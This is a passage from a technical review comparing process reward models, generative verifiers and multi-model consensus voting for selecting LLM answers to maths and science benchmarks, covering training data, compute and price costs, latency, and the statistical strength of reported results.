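The PRMs above learn to produce a score directly from the text. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead trained a generative verifier called ThinkPRM. They started from models that had already learned to reason at length, so ThinkPRM had much less to learn.

They made the training data in three steps:

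1. Take problems and solutions from PRM800K, and have a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check each solution step by step.
2. Discard any check that is too long, has no readable verdict for some step, or disagrees with a human label.
3. Continue until 1,000 checks remain, and train the verifier on their full text.

The 1,000 checks cover about 8,000 steps, so the "1,000 examples" and "8,000 labels" in descriptions of ThinkPRM refer to the same data. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a conventional PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 usable labels.

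Training on just 1,000 checks is enough because the untrained models often failed for reasons that had little to do with mathematics. Some gave their verdict in the wrong format or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words in the instruction could shift F1 by three or four points. Training fixed much of this, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points. Much of what it learned must have been how to carry out the task and when to stop.

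The labels in this data are as good as PRM800K's, but the reasoning accompanying them may not be. The filter compares only verdicts, so a check can pass by reaching the right verdict through a bad argument, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some such checks may remain. The figure of 8,000 may also understate the human labelling used, because the filter needed human labels for the rejected checks too. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that rollout labels could replace the human ones, which would again require known final answers.

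### Labels without known answers

*ScalePRM* removes that requirement. A single model, Qwen3-32B, checks each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and the majority verdict on each step becomes its label. The PRM in this study is also generative, so it needs a written check to learn from, chosen at random from those that match the majority on every step. With 8,000 problems and eight solutions to each, this produced about 63,000 training examples.

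A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 F1 on ProcessBench. One trained on labels from the same verifier with access to the correct answers scored 66.4, and one trained on single checks without answers scored 63.9. The lead over the version with answers is too small to show that answers do harm, but the verifier didn't need them here. The researchers suggest that a known answer can mislead the verifier, which tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong.

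Repeated checking removes a model's random errors, but not the ones it makes every time. The researchers marked 788 steps without looking at the automatic labels. The majority label from 16 checks agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. If the 16 checks had made independent errors at the single-check rate, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreements therefore probably come from errors the verifier repeats, although a few may be the researchers' own mistakes.

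A weaker verifier with 14 billion parameters, the same size as the PRM, also worked, and its majority labels gave 65.1 F1. The tests covered only mathematics, where the verifier is strong. *ScalePRM* needs no reference answers in principle, so it could extend to subjects that have none, but it would also be harder to check the verifier's repeated judgments in those subjects.

### What consensus needs graded problems for

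Cross-model consensus needs no labelled data to choose an answer, because it returns the panel's most common one. But the user needs graded problems to find out how often the panel is right. Liu found panels that were right 95% of the time and others that were right 40% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Liu's formula for predicting a panel's accuracy also requires known answers, because its inputs include the panel members' average accuracy and the correlation of their errors. Liu says a few hundred graded problems from the subject are enough. With the 500 problems of MATH-500, the formula gave a 90% range of 94.4% to 97.1% for the panel's accuracy. With 198 GPQA questions, the range was 33.3% to 42.9%, and with 30 AIME problems it was 67.0% to 84.1%.

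The formula doesn't save many labels. Counting the panel's correct answers on the same 500 problems gives a range of about 1.5 points either way, almost the same as the formula's 1.4. The formula's advantage is that it can also estimate what another panel member would add. Taking one of its inputs, how wrong answers cluster, from other benchmarks didn't make the predictions worse, so a user may not have to measure it again for each subject.

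A few hundred graded problems measure the rate of rare failures much less precisely than average accuracy. The most dangerous failure for a vote is a wrong answer that every member gives. The grader recorded only six of these on GPQA, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 6%. A user who plans to accept every unanimous answer without review therefore needs more graded problems than one who only wants to estimate average accuracy.

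Labels can also help in choosing which models to put on the panel. Removing either of two models from Liu's four-model panel improved its results on the 2024 AIME, but finding this out required the correct answers.

Weighting the votes helped less. Liu weighted each member by its measured accuracy, and the results stayed within 1.1 points of the plain vote. This is expected with three voters, because one member can outvote two that agree only if its weight exceeds their combined weight. The weights therefore matter mainly when all three disagree.

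*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (Kallem, 2026) used labels much more heavily. Three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered about 3,200 questions with known answers, and a small neural network learned from the results which model to trust on which question. Its inputs were the similarity of the answers, each model's stated confidence, another model's rating of the reasoning, and each model's past accuracy on that benchmark. On 800 further questions, the network beat a majority vote by 8.1 percentage points.

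The network beat the strongest single model by only 4.6 points, and that model already beat the vote by 3.5 points. A user could have used the same labels to find the strongest model and obtained a good part of the gain over the vote without training anything. The test questions came from the same four benchmarks as the training questions, so the result does not show that the network would work in a new subject. Kallem also reports sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that has only 817.

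### How far "label-free" goes

Liu describes consensus as "label-free", which is accurate in the narrow sense that running the vote requires no labels. But the models on the panel got their ability from training with a great deal of supervision, typically including example answers written by people, human ratings, and problems with answers that a program can check.

The same is true of a PRM, which developers build on a language model that has already had this training. A PRM also needs step labels, which favors consensus. But users don't have to label anything if they use a PRM that someone else has trained and released. Liu downloaded all the trained verifiers in the comparison and labelled no steps for them. If no released PRM suits the subject, the user must obtain new step labels, while the user of a panel can start at once.

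That advantage may be smaller than it looks. A subject may have no PRM because checkable answers are scarce, and the models on the panel will then have had less supervised training in it too. The panel can still vote, but the user has less reason to trust the result and more need to check it against a graded sample.

### Using agreement to train models

Agreement and trained scoring are not strict alternatives, because several models can help to label the training data for a PRM. At Waseda University and Japan's National Institute of Informatics, 榎本, 栗田 and 河原 (2026), in *アンサンブル蒸留と学習ベース集計を用いた数学的推論プロセスの検証と性能分析*, did this without rollouts. After each step of a solution, their program inserts the words "The final answer is" and measures the probability that each of three models then gives to the known correct answer. It averages the three probabilities into P and converts the average into a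 label between 0 and 1:

r = σ(log P + 5), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logarithm spreads out small probabilities. The label is 0.99 when P is 0.5, 0.94 when P is 0.1, and 0.13 when P is 0.001. A step therefore scores well once the models assign the right answer an appreciable probability. The method avoids writing out completions, but it needs known answers and access to the models' token probabilities.

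A plain majority vote over the candidates beat the best PRM on the 2025 AIME, by 19.3% to 16.0%, and on MATH-500, by 62.5% to 61.7%. The best PRM on the 2025 AIME was trained on labels averaged across three models. On the 2024 AIME, a PRM trained on labels from a single DeepSeek model beat the vote, by 20.7% to 18.0%. The models were small, and the PRM had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about how well labels from a stronger panel could work.

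Agreement can also replace the answer key when a developer trains the generator. Liu tested this on 6,000 grade-school problems. For each problem, the generator wrote eight solutions and was then trained on up to two whose answers matched a target. The target was the consensus of three other models, the generator's own majority answer, or the true answer. The table gives the change in accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points.

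| Target answer | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| The model's own majority | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Consensus produced about 80% of the gain that true answers did in both cases. But the larger model's own majority vote did slightly better than the consensus of the other models, so there is no reason from this experiment to assemble a panel at that size. Liu writes that consensus matched or beat the model's own majority vote on every benchmark, but in the reported figures it scored lower on MATH-500 and GPQA. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Liu treats differences of less than a point as noise.

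Longer training on a model's own votes can make its accuracy collapse. *ScalePRM* used the majority of a model's 16 answers as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating solutions and learns from those that earn a reward. Accuracy at first kept pace with training on true answers, then collapsed after 150 steps because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. A panel of outside models would not change as the model trains, so it should resist this failure, though the model could still learn mistakes that the panel members share. Liu's experiment used a single round of training and did not test this.

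## What does each selector cost to build and to run?

A PRM can cost a lot to build but is usually cheap to run. A panel costs little to set up, but several large models must write a full solution to every question. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many questions the user has, whether a suitable PRM already exists, and how much text the panel members write.

### One-off costs

A developer who builds a PRM needs solutions to train on, step labels, training runs and testing. Labeling steps with rollouts takes far more computation than training. By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about 2 operations (additions or multiplications) per parameter for each token it writes, while training takes about 6 per parameter for each token of data. If the completer is as large as the PRM, labeling one ten-step solution with the 36 solutions' worth of rollouts takes 2 × 36 = 72 operations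 per parameter for each token of that solution, twelve times as many as one round of training on it.

Training a verifier takes a lot of generated text even when it needs no step labels. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small outcome reward model. They started with 32,000 problems and collected one solution to each from ten models. They removed problems that resembled the test questions and problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, which left 11,420 for training.

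A larger PRM costs more to train and to run on each question. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained PRMs of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose quickly with size at first and then more slowly, so a mid-sized PRM may be better value. They also found that accuracy stayed flat early in training before it jumped, so a developer who stops too soon may pay for training and gain little accuracy.

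Adapting an existing PRM takes less compute than training a new one. Fadeeva and colleagues retrained only 46.1 million parameters of a 7-billion-parameter PRM, less than 1%, to predict whether a partial solution would succeed. They still had to generate ten continuations from each partial solution to label it, so most of the compute they saved was in training.

Users who download a finished PRM avoid these costs, but they still have to test and host it. A panel needs similar testing.

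Hosting costs depend on memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter PRM takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one GPU. A 72-billion-parameter PRM takes up 144 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard Nvidia H100. The three open-weight models in Liu's study total about 1.9 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.9 terabytes even at one byte each, so most panel users will pay a provider per token instead of hosting the models.

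### Operations per question

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, estimate that a model with P parameters needs 2PT operations to write T tokens. For the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should count only these active parameters. The same estimate works for reading T tokens. It leaves out part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, so it is too low for very long texts.

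The table applies the estimate to Liu's main experiment, assuming that every solution is T tokens long.

| Task | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B writes 12 candidates | 2 × 22 billion × 12 × T | 528 billion × T |
| A 7-billion-parameter PRM reads them | 2 × 7 billion × 12 × T | 168 billion × T |
| A 72-billion-parameter PRM reads them | 2 × 72 billion × 12 × T | 1,728 billion × T |
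| Three panel members write one solution each | 2 × 35 billion × 3 × T | 210 billion × T |

The figure of 35 billion active parameters is an average. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and Kimi-K2.5 uses about 32 billion of roughly a trillion. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its share is a guess. If it used 100 billion active parameters, the panel's total would rise to 338 billion × T.

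On these figures, the small PRM needs 20% fewer operations than the panel, and the large one needs about eight times as many as the panel. A PRM's operations increase with the number of candidates because it has to read all of them, while the panel's stay the same. The small PRM needs more operations than the panel when there are more than 15 candidates, and the large one does with as few as two.

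Generating the pool takes more operations than running either the panel or the small PRM. Including the pool, consensus takes 738 billion × T operations and the small PRM takes 696 billion × T, a difference of only 6%. Dropping the pool and letting the panel answer directly saves much more. One solution each from Qwen3-235B and the other three models takes 254 billion × T operations. A small PRM choosing among only four candidates would take about as many, at 232 billion × T, but a smaller pool is less likely to contain a correct answer.

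### Why operations are not prices

A model can read all the tokens of a finished text at once, but it writes one token at a time because each depends on the ones before it. The hardware has to run the model again for every new token and spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory instead of calculating. Providers therefore usually charge several times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads.

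In a test by Montgomery and colleagues on one H100, a 32-billion-parameter model took 1,434 seconds and 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations to write 32 solutions to a problem from the 2025 AIME. Their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier then scored all 32 in 1.66 seconds. It used 2.0% as many operations as the generator but only 0.1% as much time. The verifier read only the final write-up, not the generator's long reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) that read everything would take longer, but it would also save time by reading text instead of generating it.

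The assumption that all solutions are equally long also favors the panel. Models that reason in hidden text may write thousands of tokens before a short reply, and providers generally charge for those tokens too. If each panel member writes five times as much as the PRM reads in one candidate, the panel's total rises from 210 billion × T to 1,050 billion × T. Liu counts model calls, which doesn't account for these differences in length.

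To compare prices, a user can work out two sums:

- **Panel:** for each member, multiply the tokens it reads and writes by that member's two prices, then add up the results.
- **PRM:** multiply the number of candidates by the tokens in the question and one solution, then by the price of reading a token.

Suppose the three panel members charge $1, $2 and $12 per million output tokens, and each writes 2,000 tokens per question. Ignoring the small charge for reading the question, the panel costs 3 cents per question, and the most expensive member accounts for 80% of that. A PRM that reads twelve 2,000-token solutions at $0.20 per million tokens costs about half a cent. These prices are invented, but the gap between them is realistic enough to show that operation counts can mislead about cost. The small PRM needed only 20% fewer operations than the panel, but here it costs 84% less.

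### Is consensus "free"?

Liu describes consensus as "free at inference time", but also says that it uses several full generations, whereas a PRM needs "a single forward pass" (one run of the model over a text). Counting the votes takes almost no compute, but producing them requires generating extra solutions. In the main experiment, the system needed three panel solutions on top of the twelve candidates, or fifteen solutions per question.

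A PRM needs one forward pass per candidate, so twelve in this experiment. Processing several at once saves time but not operations. One trained verifier in the comparison, a 14-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM, also writes out its checks. If each check were as long as a solution, writing twelve would take 336 billion × T operations, more than the estimate for the panel.

Liu defends the panel's cost by arguing that users already query strong models, so the same solutions can serve as both candidates and votes. This is true when the panel's own solutions are the candidates and the user would have queried every member anyway. In the main experiment, however, the panel's solutions served only as votes. Someone who currently uses one model has to pay for each extra member.

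Liu also argues that a budget is better spent on different models than on more samples from one. On the 2024 AIME, four models answering once each scored 70.0%, while a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B scored 43.3%. But Qwen3-235B was a weak choice for this exam. A vote over twelve samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3%. Much of the four models' apparent advantage may therefore come from including stronger models. A user with a fixed budget should first check whether one of those stronger models does nearly as well alone.

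### How many questions pay for a PRM?

If a PRM costs F more to build and test than the panel costs to set up, and saves s on every question, it breaks even after F/s questions. In the example above, the PRM saves about 2.5 cents per question, so it would recover an extra $50,000 after 2 million questions. A service with 100,000 questions a day would reach that number in 20 days, but one with 1,000 a day would need five and a half years.

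The result depends on the choice of panel. The table uses the same invented prices and a generator that costs $1 per million written tokens.

| Situation | PRM's saving per question | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 cents | 2 million questions |
| All panel prices halve | 1.0 cent | 5 million |
| User drops the most expensive panel member | 0.12 cents | 42 million |
| Panel answers directly, with no pool | 0.3 cents | 16 million |

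A user who can download a suitable PRM has a much smaller one-off cost. If testing and setting it up costs $5,000, the user in the original example breaks even after only 200,000 questions.

Renting a GPU costs the same however few questions arrive. Suppose the rent is $2,000 a month and replaces the charge for each token the PRM processes. The PRM then saves the full 3 cents per question, so covering the rent takes about 67,000 questions a month. At 200,000 questions, the user saves $4,000 a month after rent and recovers $50,000 in about a year.

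These figures assume the two selectors are equally accurate. If a wrong answer costs the user $1, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 cent per question, so a small difference in accuracy can matter as much as the difference in running cost.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

The argument that a PRM takes little compute to run assumes that it only reads solutions. Singhi and colleagues tested generative verifiers, which also write out their checks. They compared two uses of the same amount of compute: generating more solutions and taking a majority vote, or generating fewer solutions and writing several checks of each.

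Generating S solutions and checking each one V times takes as much compute as generating S(1 + λV) solutions without checks, where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved competition problems, and a version of the same model trained for checking wrote the checks. Each check could be twice as long as a solution, so a solution with 32 checks took as much compute as 65 solutions without checks.

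The verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, but when the computation for checking them was included, it needed 8 times as much computation as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did better on the 2025 AIME, but it still needed 4 times as much computation to match the vote and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%.

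The extra computation improved accuracy more on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, the Llama verifier nearly doubled the vote's accuracy but used 256 times as much computation. Generative checking may therefore be worthwhile when a correct answer is valuable and the vote rarely finds it. These were mostly small, older models checking their own solutions, so the multiples may not hold for current models. They are also little guide to PRMs that score solutions without generating text.

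Montgomery and colleagues found that a verifier trained specifically to write checks needed a similar amount of compute. Checking 32 solutions once each took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, over 50% more than writing the solutions. Checking all 32 twice took 3,424 seconds, compared with 1.66 seconds for the verifier that only read them.

A check takes much less compute if the model writes only a score. In *VERDICT* (2026), a method for problems that combine text and images, three judges each rated three candidate answers. The nine ratings took 0.8 times as much compute as writing one answer, because each rating was 1 to 5 tokens long, compared with 50 to 200 for a candidate. Choosing by these ratings raised accuracy to 70.2%, from 66.9% for a random choice among the candidates. Several models can therefore help choose an answer without each writing a full solution.

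### Does checking every step buy better answers?

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared detailed step checking with voting on a similar budget. Their system checks an answer as follows:

1. A model solves the problem.
2. A second model rewrites the solution as a series of small steps, each with a reason.
3. Language-model judges check the steps, and another model screens out trivial objections.
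4. The system tries to repair rejected steps, then either certifies the answer or declines to give one.

This is a useful test of the resources detailed checking needs, although it uses prompted judges instead of a trained PRM and compares them with repeated samples from one model instead of a panel. The researchers ran the system three times on 100 GPQA questions, using Qwen3-14B to solve and judge and gpt-oss-20b to rewrite.

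The system wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question and read 71,628. One ordinary solution took 5,284 written tokens and 795 read, so eight of them took about as much writing as the system did. Gupta and colleagues accepted the vote's answer only if all eight solutions chose the same option.

| | Step checking | Eight-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 35% | 35% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 87.6% | 82.9% |
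| Written tokens per question | 44,761 | about 42,300 |
| Read tokens per question | 71,628 | about 6,400 |

The difference in accuracy was 4.8 points, with a 95% range from 8.2 points in favor of voting to 18.5 points in favor of checking, so the test was too small to show which method was more accurate. Both methods generated about 146,000 tokens for each correct answer they accepted, but checking also required much more reading.

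Voting did better with a larger budget. A unanimous vote among 30 samples, ignoring any that gave no answer, covered 41% of questions and was right on 92.7% of those. This used 1.57 times as many tokens in total as the checking system.

Much of the money spent on checking produced no verdict. The system failed to finish in 37% of attempts. In a separate test with Qwen3-14B in every role, 52 of the 88 completed problems ended with an invalid rewrite that never reached a judge. A better rewriting model might therefore reduce the cost per certified answer more than better judges would.

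A user might still use checking to get a proof as well as an answer, but outside language models accepted only 61.0% to 67.6% of the certified proofs, depending on how Gupta and colleagues combined their verdicts. In 25 of 105 cases, the answer was right but the auditor that reviewed every proof rejected the reasoning. Some rejections may be mistakes, because no person checked the verdicts and the auditors received a shortened version of each proof. Even so, the certificate is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than the 87.6% figure suggests.

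### When a single answer is already good enough

No selector can gain much if the model is nearly always right. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested repeated sampling with Gemini 2.5 models, using another model to identify the most consistent answer. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% to 99.6% at about 15 times the cost, or about 875 extra solutions for each extra correct answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, 20 samples raised the smaller Flash-Lite model's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

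Verifiers, too, may fail to improve on a majority vote that is already accurate. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested verifiers on questions about videos and found that none beat the majority vote when the vote was right more than about 87% of the time. On one benchmark, both verifiers did worse than the vote. The 87% threshold may not apply to other subjects, but a user can measure the vote's accuracy on graded problems before paying for a verifier.

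### Asking more models only when two disagree

A panel can save money by calling fewer models on easy questions. In Liu's agreement cascade, two models answer first. If they agree, the system returns their answer. If they differ, it calls two more models and takes a vote among all four. The average number of calls per question is 2 + 2d, where d is the share of questions on which the first two disagree.

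| Benchmark | First two disagree | Average calls | Cascade accuracy | Full panel | One-model vote at the same average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% | 2.07 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11% | 2.22 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| GPQA | 70% | 3.40 | 36.9% | 36.9% | 28.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 3.20 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 63% | 3.27 | 43.3% | 43.3% | 30.0% |

The cascade matched the full panel's accuracy on every benchmark, with 44% fewer calls on MATH-500 and 20% fewer on the 2024 AIME. The accuracy matched mostly because, if two of the four voters agree, the other two can at most force a tie. The cascade can therefore differ from the full panel only when the full vote would have split two against two.

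The comparison with a one-model vote is less informative, because a vote has little chance to improve accuracy at two or three calls per question. Two samples can only agree or tie. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with small open-weight models. On its version of MATH-500, which added altered problems, one sample was right 51.6% of the time, a two-sample vote 51.8%, a three-sample vote 54.9% and a four-sample vote 56.4%.

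Stopping early also misses some disagreement. The first two models agreed on 89% of MATH-500 problems, but all four agreed on only 85%, so on about 4% of problems the cascade accepted an answer when at least one of the other two models would have answered differently. On GPQA, the figure was about 17%. A user who treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is safe needs to run all four models.

Call counts may also overstate or understate the money saved. If the first two models are cheap and the other two expensive, skipping the second round saves a larger share of the money than of the calls. But the questions that still reach the second round are the difficult ones, where models tend to write more, and this reduces the saving.

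A system can likewise call a verifier only when the candidates disagree. Agrawal and colleagues did this, using a stronger language model as the checker. Four samples disagreed on 26% of grade-school problems and 62% of competition problems, so the system could skip the check on the rest. This saves less with a PRM that scores candidates without generating text, because that scoring already takes little compute.

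### How long the user waits

Panel members can work at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one. They can also start while the generator is still writing the candidate pool. A PRM has to wait for finished candidates, but then adds little delay. If the panel includes a slow reasoning model, the PRM may well return an answer first, even with a larger pool.

A system with three voters and an answer pool can stop waiting as soon as two voters agree on an answer in the pool, because the third cannot outvote them. This keeps one slow provider from delaying every question, though the provider may still charge for the unfinished answer.

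The cascade makes fewer calls than a full panel but can take twice as long. If every model takes 30 seconds, a full panel run in parallel takes 30 seconds. The cascade takes 30 seconds when the first two models agree and 60 when they don't. At Liu's disagreement rates, the average would be 33 seconds on MATH-500 and 48 on the 2024 AIME.

Average times can understate how long some users wait. In Agrawal and colleagues' test on grade-school problems, the four-sample vote took 6.5 seconds on average. The most detailed form of checking added an average of 7.2 seconds across all questions, but it ran on only about a quarter of them and took 27.8 seconds each time. On competition problems, the vote took 31.8 seconds, compared with 44.7 when the checker reasoned freely and 72.9 when it had to fill in a detailed form.

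Generating more candidates on the same hardware also lengthens the wait. On Montgomery and colleagues' single GPU, one solution took 273 seconds and four took 288, because the GPU could generate several at once with little slowdown. Eight took 448 seconds and 32 took 1,434, so the wait grows nearly in proportion to the number of candidates once the GPU is busy.

Using a PRM during generation adds more delay. At its mildest setting, Fadeeva and colleagues' method rejected all five permitted attempts on about 46% of steps, so it often wrote five steps to keep one. The researchers report that it still wrote less text overall than the methods they compared it with. Chen and colleagues found that choosing among finished solutions worked best when time was short, and that a more elaborate PRM-guided search overtook it only when the system had much longer to run.

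## Which selector picks more correct answers from the same candidates?

In Liu's comparison, cross-model consensus picked at least as many correct answers as every trained verifier on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the step-scoring verifiers on MATH-500 is probably real, but it did not clearly beat the strongest verifier on that benchmark. The result doesn't show that agreement is a better way to choose, because the panel members could solve problems that the generator could not.

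### The head-to-head results

Every selector chose from the same twelve Qwen3-235B candidates for each problem. The consensus panel was DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Three of the four trained verifiers, Qwen's 7B and 72B PRMs and ThinkPRM-14B, evaluate individual steps. The fourth, AceMath-72B, is an outcome reward model. The table shows the percentage of problems each selector got right.

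| Selector | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| AceMath-72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Cross-model consensus | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Oracle | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

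AceMath, which doesn't score steps, was the best trained verifier on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME and tied for best on the 2025 AIME. Consensus beat the best of the three step-scoring verifiers on each benchmark, by 2.0 points on MATH-500, 6.7 on the 2024 AIME, 3.3 on the 2025 AIME, and 3.6 on GPQA.

Most of these leads amount to a few problems. On MATH-500, consensus picked the correct answer on 483 problems, AceMath on 478, self-consistency on 476 and the 72B PRM on 473. On GPQA, consensus picked correctly on 71, self-consistency on 66 and the 72B PRM on 64.

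Liu tested the differences with a paired bootstrap, which redraws the problems at random many times and counts how often the lead disappears. On MATH-500, consensus significantly beat all three step-scoring verifiers (p ≤ 0.014), but its five-problem lead over AceMath could be due to chance (p = 0.142). On GPQA, consensus significantly beat AceMath, the 7B PRM and ThinkPRM (p ≤ 0.025), but not the 72B PRM or self-consistency.

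These tests are one-sided, so they can only detect a lead for consensus. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, raising the weakest significant GPQA result to about 0.05. There are also sixteen comparisons, covering four verifiers on four benchmarks, and each would have a 5% chance of passing the usual significance threshold if the selectors were equally good.

Consensus has its most impressive-looking result on the 2024 AIME, where it matches the oracle and leads self-consistency by 20 points, or six of the thirty problems. Consensus chose a correct answer on all 17 problems that had one in the pool, while self-consistency did so on 11 of them. Because consensus lost no problem to self-consistency, its lead disappears in a bootstrap only if none of those six problems is drawn in thirty tries. The probability of that is (24/30)³⁰, or 0.0012, which matches the reported p = 0.001.

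An exact sign test is more suitable for so few disagreements. If the two selectors were equally likely to win each problem on which they differed, the chance that a selector named in advance would win all six is (1/2)⁶ = 0.016, or 0.031 for a two-sided test. The lead is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than reported. Consensus beat the 72B PRM on only two problems and lost on none, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

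The 2025 AIME result is uncertain because the paper gives two scores for consensus on what should be the same panel and candidates. The score is 40.0% in the main comparison and in two others, but 33.3% in the table on open-weight panels, a difference of two problems. The lower score may be a copying error. If it is correct, consensus only tied self-consistency and both Qwen PRMs, and did worse than AceMath and ThinkPRM.

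In Liu's paper, consensus closed the whole gap between self-consistency and the oracle on the 2024 AIME, 67% of it on the 2025 AIME, 41% on MATH-500 and 13% on GPQA. The abstract says that consensus closes the whole gap on competition mathematics, but this is true only of the 2024 AIME.

### Did the trained verifiers get a fair chance?

Picking the candidate with the highest verifier score did worse than self-consistency, a plain vote, for three of the four verifiers on MATH-500 and for all four on GPQA. Kuang and colleagues describe the same problem with PRMs and get better results by using the scores as weights in a vote. In their tests of 35 generator-PRM pairs, even the simplest weighted vote was a stronger baseline than picking the top score. Liu did not test a weighted vote, so that comparison is between consensus and one of the weaker ways of using step scores.

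The GPQA comparison is also limited because all four verifiers specialize in mathematics. Their low scores on science questions show that they transfer poorly, but not how a PRM trained for science would do. Such PRMs are less common, though some, such as VersaPRM, were trained on several subjects. If only mathematics PRMs are available, self-consistency is the sensible alternative on science questions, and consensus did not significantly beat it on this pool.

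Liu included a safeguard that would replace a weak verifier with self-consistency if its scores separated correct candidates from wrong ones with an AUROC below 0.6. Only ThinkPRM on GPQA fell below this threshold, at 0.556, but the main table still shows its raw score of 26.8%. Applying the safeguard raises that score to 33.3% and cuts consensus's lead from 18 questions to five, a difference that is no longer significant. At a stricter threshold of 0.65, both Qwen PRMs would also rise to 33.3%.

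Passing the test doesn't show that a verifier can choose well. The AUROC pools the candidates from all problems, so a verifier can do well by giving higher scores to candidates for easy problems, even if it can't tell the correct and incorrect candidates for a single problem apart. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B PRM had an AUROC of 0.77 but picked a correct answer on only 10 of the 17 problems that had a correct candidate, one fewer than self-consistency.

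The choice of benchmarks also limits the comparison. On MATH-500, the oracle beat self-consistency by only 17 problems, so even a perfect selector could have gained little. Liu did not run the trained verifiers on OlympiadBench, which would have been far more informative. On its 674 mathematics problems, the oracle beat self-consistency by 13.7 points, or about 92 problems. Consensus scored 72.6% there, compared with 65.4% for self-consistency, which is the study's best evidence that consensus beats a one-model vote in mathematics.

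The verifiers were also older than the models on the panel. The papers introducing the verifiers date from December 2024 to April 2025, while DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after that. The age gap might not matter if newer PRMs are no better, but the study doesn't show whether they are.

### Better at choosing, or better at solving?

Selectors can differ in capability even when they choose from the same candidates. If the panel solves a problem that the generator usually gets wrong, the panel can pick out the rare correct candidate without special skill at judging solutions.

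The panel had that ability. When it answered the 2024 AIME directly, it got 21 problems right, including at least four that the generator got wrong in all twelve attempts.

*Selecting or Solving?*, the study of verifiers for questions about videos, offers a way to measure this. Its researchers had a second model choose among the generator's candidates, then had the same model answer the question without seeing them. They call the difference the selection increment:

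selection increment = accuracy when choosing among candidates − accuracy when answering alone.

A model can beat the majority vote even when seeing the candidate answers makes it less accurate. On TempCompass, a video benchmark, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 chose the right answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the vote, but it was about a point more accurate when it answered without the candidates. A user would have done better to ask Muse Spark directly. On another benchmark, Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the vote by 3.1 points and was 7.9 points more accurate with the candidates than without them.

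The increment for Liu's panel can be calculated the same way, by subtracting the second column of the table below from the first. One caveat is that Qwen3-235B has a full vote when the panel answers directly but not when it selects. The last two columns give the results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator.

| Benchmark | Consensus on Qwen's pool | Panel answers directly | Self-consistency, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Consensus on DeepSeek's pool |
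|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 63.3 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| MATH-500 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 76.9 |
| GPQA | 35.9 | 36.9 | 28.8 | 35.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.2 | 45.8 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | 97.2 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.2 |

With Qwen's pool, the increment is −13.3 points on the 2024 AIME, −3.3 on the 2025 AIME and within about a point of zero everywhere else. Someone who already had this panel would therefore have gained almost nothing from Qwen's twelve candidates and would have done much worse on the 2024 AIME.

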